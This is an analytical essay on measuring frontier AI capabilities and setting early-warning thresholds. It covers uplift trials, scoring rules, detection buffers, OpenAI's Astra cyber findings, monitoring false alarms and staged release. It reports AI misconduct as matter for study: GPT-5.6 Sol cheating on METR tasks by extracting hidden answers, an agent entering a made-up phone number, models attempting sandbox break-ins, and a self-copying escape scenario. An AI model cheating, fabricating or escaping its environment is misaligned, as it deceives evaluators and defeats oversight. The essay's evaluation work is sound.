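The direction of this result seems secure, but its size is doubtful. Only 18.4 per cent of the papers that the auditors could read in full gave the date of their tests, so the auditors had to estimate the rest. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a rating, the median gap was only 3.52 points. If the estimated dates were too late, the models would look more out of date than they were when tested. Researchers who take care to record the date may also be more likely to use a recent model.

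Many papers also give too little detail about how the models were run. Among full papers on models that can reason at length before answering, 21.2 per cent stated whether that feature was on. Yet 52.5 per cent of all abstracts (margin of error 47.3 to 57.9) drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A hospital manager might read that AI cannot diagnose rashes, when the study had tested a cheap model from two years earlier with its reasoning switched off.

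Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with newer models, and they point out that a study's findings are not necessarily wrong because it tested a model weaker than the best one. Some of the reported failures would probably happen again with newer models. A newer model can usually do a task that an older one did, so findings of success last, but a finding that "AI" failed may be out of date before it is published.

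### Answers on paper and work in a laboratory

Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a task is specified precisely enough for a computer to mark, developers can also train a model on it. Test questions also leak into training text. Even a score unaffected by these problems can mislead people if they read it as a measure of something the test didn't include.

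Götting and colleagues (2025) built the Virology Capabilities Test with help from dozens of virologists, to cover the practical troubleshooting that people normally learn at the bench. Expert virologists scored about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions and gives an expert score of 21.1 per cent on the 107 that need no images. It also says that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end.

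One worry is that a model that outscores virologists could enable a beginner to do similar work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that stood in for the stages of a virology project. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

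The main question was how many people would complete a core sequence of three tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group.

Nine successes in total are too few to show much about whether the models helped. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models was 6.6 per cent, the rate with them could plausibly have been anything from about 1.6 to 17 per cent. Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher rate.

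The researchers designed the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would finish, many more than did. The ratio of those rates, 2.15, lies inside the interval, so the trial did not rule out the effect it was designed to detect. Given how few people finished, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A reader who had thought it equally likely that models double the odds or do nothing, and who learned only that the trial had found no significant difference, should lower her estimate for the doubling from 50 to about 40 per cent.

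Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. On one of the core tasks, 69 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. The model group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a statistical analysis of all five tasks together, the researchers estimated that participants were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with an AI model's help, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it uses much more of the data.

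Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why such high test scores led to so little in practice, and I find it hard to choose between them.

Experts write the questions in written tests, and they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, while a beginner often can't do either. The models frequently gave wrong advice on one task, and the participants had no way to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if much of the skill is tacit and easier to pick up by watching. Alternatively, the participants may have got less out of the models than a practised user would have. They had four hours of training with them, and 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

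The trial measured a beginner working with a model, whereas the virology test measures a model alone, so the two results do not contradict each other. The trial does not show what a trained biologist could do with the same models, or what a beginner could do with better software. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder for everyone.

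The models are also old by now. Most dated from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 arrived only partway through the trial. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Good engineering and poor research

In AI research, models do very well on tasks with a score to improve, such as making a small program train faster, and some forecasts of very rapid progress assume that they will soon do the rest of a researcher's job. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could do this other work. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent could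 not look up the answers. It had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and separate money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, one got a 2 and the other a 1. The reviewers complained of badly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow and nearly unreadable prose.

The agents had done all the engineering, though. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' mistakes were mostly in judgement. They began with sensible ideas, dropped them after small and weak experiments, and then spent days qualifying a dull negative result. When an automated reviewer repeatedly rated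 the paper as not good enough, they added caveats. Both finished with more than half of their running budget unspent.

The failures might have come from the scaffold, the software around the model. To check, the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, and most of the same failures recurred. This agent had the opposite budget problem and spent all its money in just over two days. The result makes the scaffold a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because the team spent less time tuning the second one. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

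Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this. Bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the scores were so low. More seriously, no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days. The original research had taken months, and a good doctoral student with less than a week might have produced a poor paper too.

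The study is still useful evidence that a high score on well-defined research tasks isn't a sign that a model can run a research project. It provides less evidence about how much models speed up research when people choose the questions and notice the dead ends.

### Eleven hours or 270

Sometimes testers have all the results and still cannot determine the score. This happened to METR (2026) in June, when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

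| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the testers leave those runs out, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 per cent, so these tasks would lie beyond the horizon under the first rule, exactly on it under the second, and within it under the third.

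The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval.

The best way to score runs in which a model cheats depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that wants working software should count them as failures, because cheating would not give it the software. Harding and Sharadin's account of capability favours leaving these runs out, since a model that steals the answer is not attempting the task. But if the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, the remaining runs will overstate its ability. Someone worried about break-ins might treat the cheating as evidence of a relevant skill.

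METR regarded none of the three figures as a robust measurement. Its judgement that the model was not far ahead of its rivals was reasonable, but because the test gave no clear answer, it relied on a forecast from the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI also had to approve the published account, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

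### Letting the model do the real job

One remedy is to give the model a real task instead of a simulated one. In what Kapoor and colleagues call an open-world evaluation, the model works on one long task, usually in the real world. People help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and experts read the record of what it did instead of relying on a single score.

In the first trial, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The programming was easy, and the trial was meant to test whether the agent could handle the accounts, forms, privacy policy and review that come after it. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost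 track of a password it had been given.

The record also included problems that a pass mark would not have shown. The agent entered a made-up telephone number on Apple's form, and the finished app had a sound switch that did nothing.

The trial cost about $1,000, and harder jobs cost much more. Only $25 of the $1,000 went on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. Setup took another $50 and eight hours of human work.

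| Task | Time | Approximate cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone app | 10 days | $1,000 | Published, with small defects |
| Web browser | 1 week | $10,000–50,000 | Displayed real websites, but far from ready for ordinary use |
| C compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run | 2 weeks | $20,000 | Handled very large programs, but produced slow code |

Most such trials are run only once because of these costs. Thirty trials would cost $30,000 for the app and $600,000 for the compiler, and all thirty would have to succeed to rule out a failure rate above about 10 per cent. Kapoor and colleagues accept that single trials cannot rank models, because the same model may do better or worse next time. The trials are also hard to repeat exactly, since the internet changes and later models may find accounts of earlier trials online.

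Human help also makes the results harder to interpret. A model working alone might fail because of a login screen that any user could have dealt with, but if a person helps too much, they may have done the difficult part themselves. The best protection is to publish a record of every intervention, so that readers can judge for themselves.

Trials can also burden people outside them. Apple's staff had to review an app that existed only as an experiment, and the researchers warned the company four weeks before publishing that agents might soon submit such apps in large numbers. The burden in that case was small, but nobody could justify testing an attack on a working hospital in the same way.

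## Giving early warning when capability is uncertain

Developers and governments have to decide what to do about a new AI model while people still disagree about what its test results mean. Many developers now rely on a warning scheme that works much like flood warnings on a river. A town picks a mark on an upstream gauge and agrees to evacuate when the water reaches it. High water upstream is a precursor, since it comes before high water in the streets. The town has to set the mark low enough for everyone to get out in time, which creates a safety buffer. It also has to decide how often someone reads the gauge and who gives the order to evacuate. If a flood can arrive overnight, weekly readings are little use even if the mark is well chosen.

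An AI developer has less evidence than the town, because it has nothing comparable to the record of a hundred earlier floods. Floodwater also has to pass the gauge before it reaches the streets, whereas nothing guarantees that a model will trigger a warning test before it can cause harm.

### From tripwires to company policy

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) was an early attempt to explain where to set capability thresholds. A tripwire, in Karnofsky's sense, is a capability that commits a developer to costly protections, and to delay if the protections are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to ensure that ordinary users could not easily get that help.

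He wanted tripwires only for dangers that are expensive to guard against, because a developer can deal with the others straight away. He also required a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a smaller but real chance of one costing more than $100 billion. His six candidates included greatly speeding up the discovery of software flaws and automating AI research.

Karnofsky paired each tripwire with what he called a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. For the weapons tripwire, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task of the same difficulty. Evaluators could then design tests that were easier to run, covering skills a model would need to pass the limit eval. A model that failed these tests would probably fail the limit eval too. A model that passed the limit eval might still be harmless in the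 real world, but nobody would have a practical way to find out, so Karnofsky thought developers should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

The eight-week laboratory trial with novices came fairly close to a limit eval, but most of its models were out of date by the time the results appeared.

When Karnofsky wrote, three companies had published fairly detailed policies of this kind. A year later twelve had, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded their policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. No company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such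 as "may consider" about important steps like pausing development.

These grades are for documents, so they share the weakness of readiness ratings. Vagueness is still a serious fault in such documents, because people agree on a response beforehand to avoid arguing about it a week before a launch.

Some of the promises now have legal force. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own policy, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine would pay for five hours of the 100,000-chip training run in the earlier example. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice.

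The models have changed more than the policies. Karnofsky observed that the tests of 2024 were much easier than the dangerous tasks they stood for, and that people found them reassuring because models did badly even on these easier tests. Once a model passes such a test, that reason for reassurance is gone.

### How late a warning can come

Even good tests may miss a dangerous ability at first, so the buffer has to cover the delay in detecting it. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) calculated this delay under simple assumptions. They put danger on a single scale and spread tests along it, from mild to severe. In their model, an AI system always fails tests above its true level, and each test below that level may or may not detect the ability. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects it, so the estimate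 is a lower bound on the true level.

Test sensitivity, written k, is the rate at which the tests catch the ability per unit of the scale. Suppose a system is d units past the threshold, and divide that stretch into many small steps of width h. The tests in one step all miss with a probability of about 1 − kh. The tests in every step miss with a probability of (1 − kh)^(d/h), which approaches exp(−kd) as the steps get smaller. So:

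chance of having detected the crossing = 1 − exp(−kd)

| Units past the threshold | Weaker tests (k = 0.5) | Stronger tests (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 86% |
| 2 | 63% | 98% |
| 3 | 78% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

These two values of k fit Bova and colleagues' main example. Once a system is high on the scale, its true level is on average 1/k above the estimate, which is two units with the weaker tests and half a unit with the stronger ones.

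The same formula gives the size of the buffer. For a 95 per cent chance of a warning before harm becomes possible, exp(−kd) has to be 0.05, which puts the warning level about 3/k units below the harmful one, or 6 units with the weaker tests and 1.5 with the stronger. For a 99 per cent chance, the buffers grow to 9.2 and 2.3 units.

To turn units into months, suppose one unit is a doubling of METR's time horizon and each doubling takes four months. The weaker tests then require a buffer of 24 months, during which the horizon grows 64-fold. If harm became possible at a horizon of 64 hours, the developer would have to set its warning level at one hour. With the stronger tests, the buffer is six months and the warning level is about 23 hours.

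Testing and responding also take time, which the formula leaves out. A developer can add it like this:

buffer in units = 3/k + (months between tests + months needed to respond) ÷ months per unit

Suppose the developer has the stronger tests, runs them every three months and needs five months to put protections in place. At four months per doubling, it needs 1.5 units for detection and 2 for the eight months of waiting and responding, a total of 3.5 units, or 14 months. If progress speeds up to a doubling every 89 days, those eight months use up 2.7 units, leaving less than 0.8 of a unit for detection. With the same tests, the chance of a warning in time falls from 95 to 78 per cent.

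The position of the tests on the scale also matters. Bova and colleagues put the threshold at level 5 on a scale that ends at 10, then let k drop to 0.1 above level 6 to represent a case where nobody has built the harder tests. With the weaker tests, the chance of never noticing the crossing rises from 8 to 41 per cent. With the stronger tests, it rises only to 9 per cent, because they usually detect the crossing while the system is between levels 5 and 6. Putting all the good tests above level 6 delays the warning and hides the approach to the threshold, so people have no reason to prepare. Bova and colleagues therefore advise splitting the money between tests near the current level and harder tests for later.

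Nobody knows what k is for real tests. Bova and colleagues could not work it out from published evaluations, and they say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The calculation excludes false alarms, for example, and treats danger as having a single dimension. Tests can also share a flaw, such as a token budget that is too small, in which case doubling the number of tests does not double k. If more capable systems are better at hiding what they can do, k falls when detection matters most. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing schemes than for setting a date. For instance, it implies that halving the sensitivity of tests doubles the part of the buffer that covers detection. Sensitivity could easily fall that much if competition cuts the time for testing.

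### Acting before anyone has confirmed the danger

A developer can wait until tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, or it can act as soon as it cannot rule the ability out. Waiting for proof leaves the public exposed during the delay that Bova and colleagues describe. But ruling an ability out requires an upper bound on what the model can do, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that present testing methods cannot supply one. Read literally, the "cannot rule out" rule would therefore apply to every model. In practice, developers have used it when test results were too strong to dismiss.

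Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could seriously help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, but it said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It released the model with the stricter protections its policy required for that level of capability, including filters aimed at such weapons and stronger defences against theft of the weights.

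OpenAI used the rule at a higher level of danger in August 2026. Under the version of its *Preparedness Framework* then in force, a model with "High" capability needed safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needed them during development. A model reached the Critical level in computer security if it could either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

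On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its coming model Astra. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all uses in which the model could act through other software. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that development would also slow until the right safeguards were in place.

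On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones. In that test, Astra used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-run trials, it broke out of a well-defended web browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

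So the precaution looked right after 25 days, at least by OpenAI's own judgement. Some outside evidence supports that judgement. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that Astra completed the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated attack in all 11 uninterrupted runs, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A setup error had started the models further inside the network than the institute intended, so the result is better evidence of Astra's advantage over Sol than of Critical capability.

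The warning still came late. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in computer security in February, which gave it about six months to prepare for the next level. On 18 August a significant part of its work with Astra was still on hold while engineers moved that work to safer systems. In the formula's terms, the response took longer than the buffer allowed. The attack on Hugging Face also happened in July, before OpenAI had judged any model Critical, so serious harm was possible below that threshold.

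OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, with the Critical ability confirmed. It argued that the model would seldom attempt an attack and that other safeguards would stop most attempts. In one test, researchers gave models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests designed to get round its training, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59 per cent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. The safety of the release therefore depends heavily on how well separate filters and account checks catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

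### When the rule depends on rivals

In its earlier policies, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. It dropped that promise in its February 2026 rewrite. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the new version makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by rivals.

There is a reasonable argument for letting a developer's response depend on what its rivals do. If one developer stops and the others continue, the most capable models may come from companies that take less care, and the one that stopped loses its influence over the rest. But such a response is no longer fully agreed in advance. Stelling and colleagues warn that if every company measures its risk against its competitors, standards could fall across the industry without anyone clearly breaking a promise.

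Anthropic later did more than its new policy required. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that in November the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had forced it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it needed stronger safeguards first. Smaller experiments continued. A written policy therefore seems to be a weak guide to what a developer will do under pressure, which may be more or less than the policy requires.

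### The price of a false alarm

When a flood warning empties a town unnecessarily, people lose a night's sleep and some trade. False alarms about AI can do much more damage, some of it to people who are trying to prevent harm.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It also estimates that the company's new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitored. The "cannot rule out" rule applies here to individual alerts. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security limit, staff should stop the work unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

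ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that after another isolation failure in September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a control that takes at most 35 seconds to stop research models from producing output. If stopping takes seconds, most of the time lost must go to working out when it is safe to start again.

OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would also sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including defending computers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), people using OpenAI's own applications may be able to review the interrupted action, but a task running through another company's software stops. If an engineer loses access to the tool while repairing a security flaw, the flaw stays open for longer.

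When dangers are rare, false alarms are hard to avoid. Suppose customers run a million tasks a day, five of them are dangerous, and the monitor catches all five. If it also wrongly stops one harmless task in 10,000, it will interrupt about 100 harmless tasks a day, and 95 per cent of its alarms will be false. Staff who see mostly false alarms may start to approve flagged tasks without checking them.

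Choosing between the two rules for whole models involves a similar trade-off. Imagine 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A developer that waits for proof might catch 6 of the 10 and wrongly restrict 2 harmless ones. A developer that acts on doubt might catch 9 and wrongly restrict 18. Acting on doubt stops three more dangerous models but causes 16 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm. Missing a model that could help to start a pandemic would do that much harm, but missing one that writes slightly better spam probably would not.

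A developer can also calculate how likely a catastrophe must be to justify a delay. If a delay costs $200 million and would entirely prevent a $10 billion catastrophe, it is worth the money once the chance of the catastrophe without it is above 2 per cent. If the delay would prevent only half the damage, the figure is 4 per cent. "We cannot rule it out" would be a much clearer rule with a number like this attached. The developer shouldn't choose the number alone, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the organisation.

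### Declaring what the tests assume

People who accept all this still disagree about how far to rely on tests. One view is that tests with buffers are good enough for now. The best reason, given by Karnofsky, is that developers are building more capable models whether or not the research is finished. If companies had waited for thorough studies before adopting any policy, they might have gone years without protections. Companies can also improve an imperfect threshold as they use it.

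This view is strong when a model does badly on tests it would have to pass before it could do harm, and when the testers have tried hard to get its best work. By September 2026, these conditions no longer both held for Astra in computer security. That does not refute the view, since Karnofsky himself advises assuming danger once a model passes the hardest tests. But the developer then has to show that its safeguards work, which is a different question from what the model can do.

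Barnett and Thiergart think that developers should not use tests to support a claim of safety unless they publish the assumptions behind the tests and justify each one to outside experts. For a model that already exists, the developer would have to show that it had considered every important way the model could do harm, that its testers had drawn out the model's abilities well enough, and that its proxy tasks were valid. A proxy is valid here only if a model that fails it must also fail at the dangerous task. Lock-picking, for example, is not a valid proxy for burglary, because someone who can't pick a lock may still be able to climb through a window.

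Forecasts about future models need further assumptions. The precursor has to be necessary for the dangerous ability, and it has to appear early enough for someone to notice it and stop. Barnett and Thiergart point out that both abilities might come from the same improvement and appear together, which would leave no buffer. They say that nobody can currently predict whether there will be a buffer or how large it will be. The developer would also have to track everything that makes models more capable, including computing power, better data and new training methods. Barnett and Thiergart think this tracking may be achievable.

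They propose that development should not continue unless the assumptions are adequately justified, and they believe several cannot be justified today. Their rule would stop much of the work at the leading companies, at least where a developer relies on tests to show that a model could not cause a catastrophe on its own. People who think the danger is remote will find this far too strict, while those who think a catastrophe is fairly likely will reply that other industries must justify their safety before they operate. This disagreement is mostly about how likely and how bad the harm would be, so better tests would settle only part of it.

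Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without the halt. If a developer writes down in March that no model will be able to do B before it can do A, anyone can check in September whether that was true. After a few years, people would have a record of which assumptions tend to fail. But companies might learn to write convincing justifications, as ministries can learn to write convincing plans.

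Practice has moved some way towards this position. Since 2025 OpenAI has written reports on how well its safeguards work, as its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the revised framework clearly better than the old one, but complained that it generally did not specify how sure the company had to be. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. The review bodies it names belong to the company or to the foundation behind it, so this still falls short of the outside judgement that Barnett and Thiergart want. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI has also called for developers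 to prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold.

### Preparing without a forecast

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky would have put less effort into warnings. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he distinguished anticipation, predicting and preventing a particular danger, from resilience, the ability to cope with a danger once it appears. He argued that societies usually rely too much on anticipation when they know little about what is coming, because money spent on a danger that never arrives is mostly wasted, while general resources such as wealth, knowledge and good communications help with nearly any emergency. He also argued that blocking a new technology because of its risks can block the safety improvements it would have brought.

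Resilience depends on surviving the first harm. It suits many computer attacks, because the victims can restore their data and repair the flaw, but it suits an engineered pandemic much less well, because lessons learned afterwards can't help those who died. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation makes sense for dangers that people understand well and can expect with some confidence. AI is a difficult case for his view because some of its dangers may be both poorly understood and irreversible.

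Mengesha and colleagues have tried to turn the idea into a method for governments. They start with a varied set of scenarios instead of the most likely ones, and ask which government capabilities each would require. In one scenario, an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers. Someone has to detect this, and an agency has to take charge, with the legal power to make the owner of the computers shut them down. A capability that helps in many scenarios is worth having whichever of them happens.

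The full exercise would cover 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios, or 1,820 judgements per rater. In the pilot, the researchers themselves rated only 13 of the capabilities, with at most two ratings for each. Organising the government's own response and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. In the most demanding scenario, about losing control of an AI system, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute. The researchers say these rankings are tentative, which is appropriate given how few people produced them.

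As with the ministry's twenty steps, if twelve independent capabilities each work 90 per cent of the time, all twelve will work at once only 28 per cent of the time.

The method also has an important gap. When the researchers rated whether a government could improvise a response in time, they assumed a "generically competent government". They acknowledge that real governments differ and would need a separate audit. A government that adopted the method would therefore avoid having to predict what AI can do, but would still have to predict its own capability, which is the kind of judgement that went wrong with the Global Health Security Index and the Afghan police.

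That may still be a better problem to have, because a government can hold an unannounced drill of its own emergency staff much more safely than anyone can test a dangerous model in the open. But the method does not specify when to spend money on capabilities that only some futures require. Somebody has to watch for signs that those futures are getting closer, so even this approach needs a warning scheme.

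### Release in stages

A developer that can't determine what a model can do beforehand can let it attempt real work under limits, then relax the limits as evidence comes in. OpenAI now separates research in closed systems, use by its own staff, and release to the public. For Astra it added another step. Only a small group of testers could use the most advanced computer security abilities at first, and more people working on defence would get access later.

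Releasing a model to a limited group of users first tries it on the tasks that people actually give it, and can reveal problems that no test designer thought of. How much it reveals depends on how many tasks those users run. If they ran 100,000 tasks and the model took no unauthorised action in any of them, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 3 in 100,000. With ten million tasks a day after a full release, that rate could still mean up to about 300 unauthorised actions a day. The calculation assumes that the developer would have noticed every unauthorised action and that later users will give the model similar work.

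The last assumption fails badly for deliberate misuse. A developer chooses its first testers because it trusts them, so a month in which none of them attacks a hospital is very little evidence of what criminals will do. Staged release therefore provides much better evidence about accidents than about deliberate misuse.

It does help with a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from a thousand testers in an afternoon. Withdrawing it from ten million customers would be far more disruptive, and if the developer has published the weights, it can't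 withdraw the model at all.

Changing course can also become harder before the public has used a model. Training is expensive, and investors expect a return. UA.News reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its first public sale of shares eleven days before it announced its delay. The company could still delay, but it now has to explain any delay to many more investors.

A developer can make a new model easier to withdraw by keeping the previous one running and by telling customers in advance that it may suspend the new one. Customers also have to keep some other way of doing the work. A hospital that has already let go of the staff who used to read its scans cannot easily go back to them, regardless of the terms of its contract.
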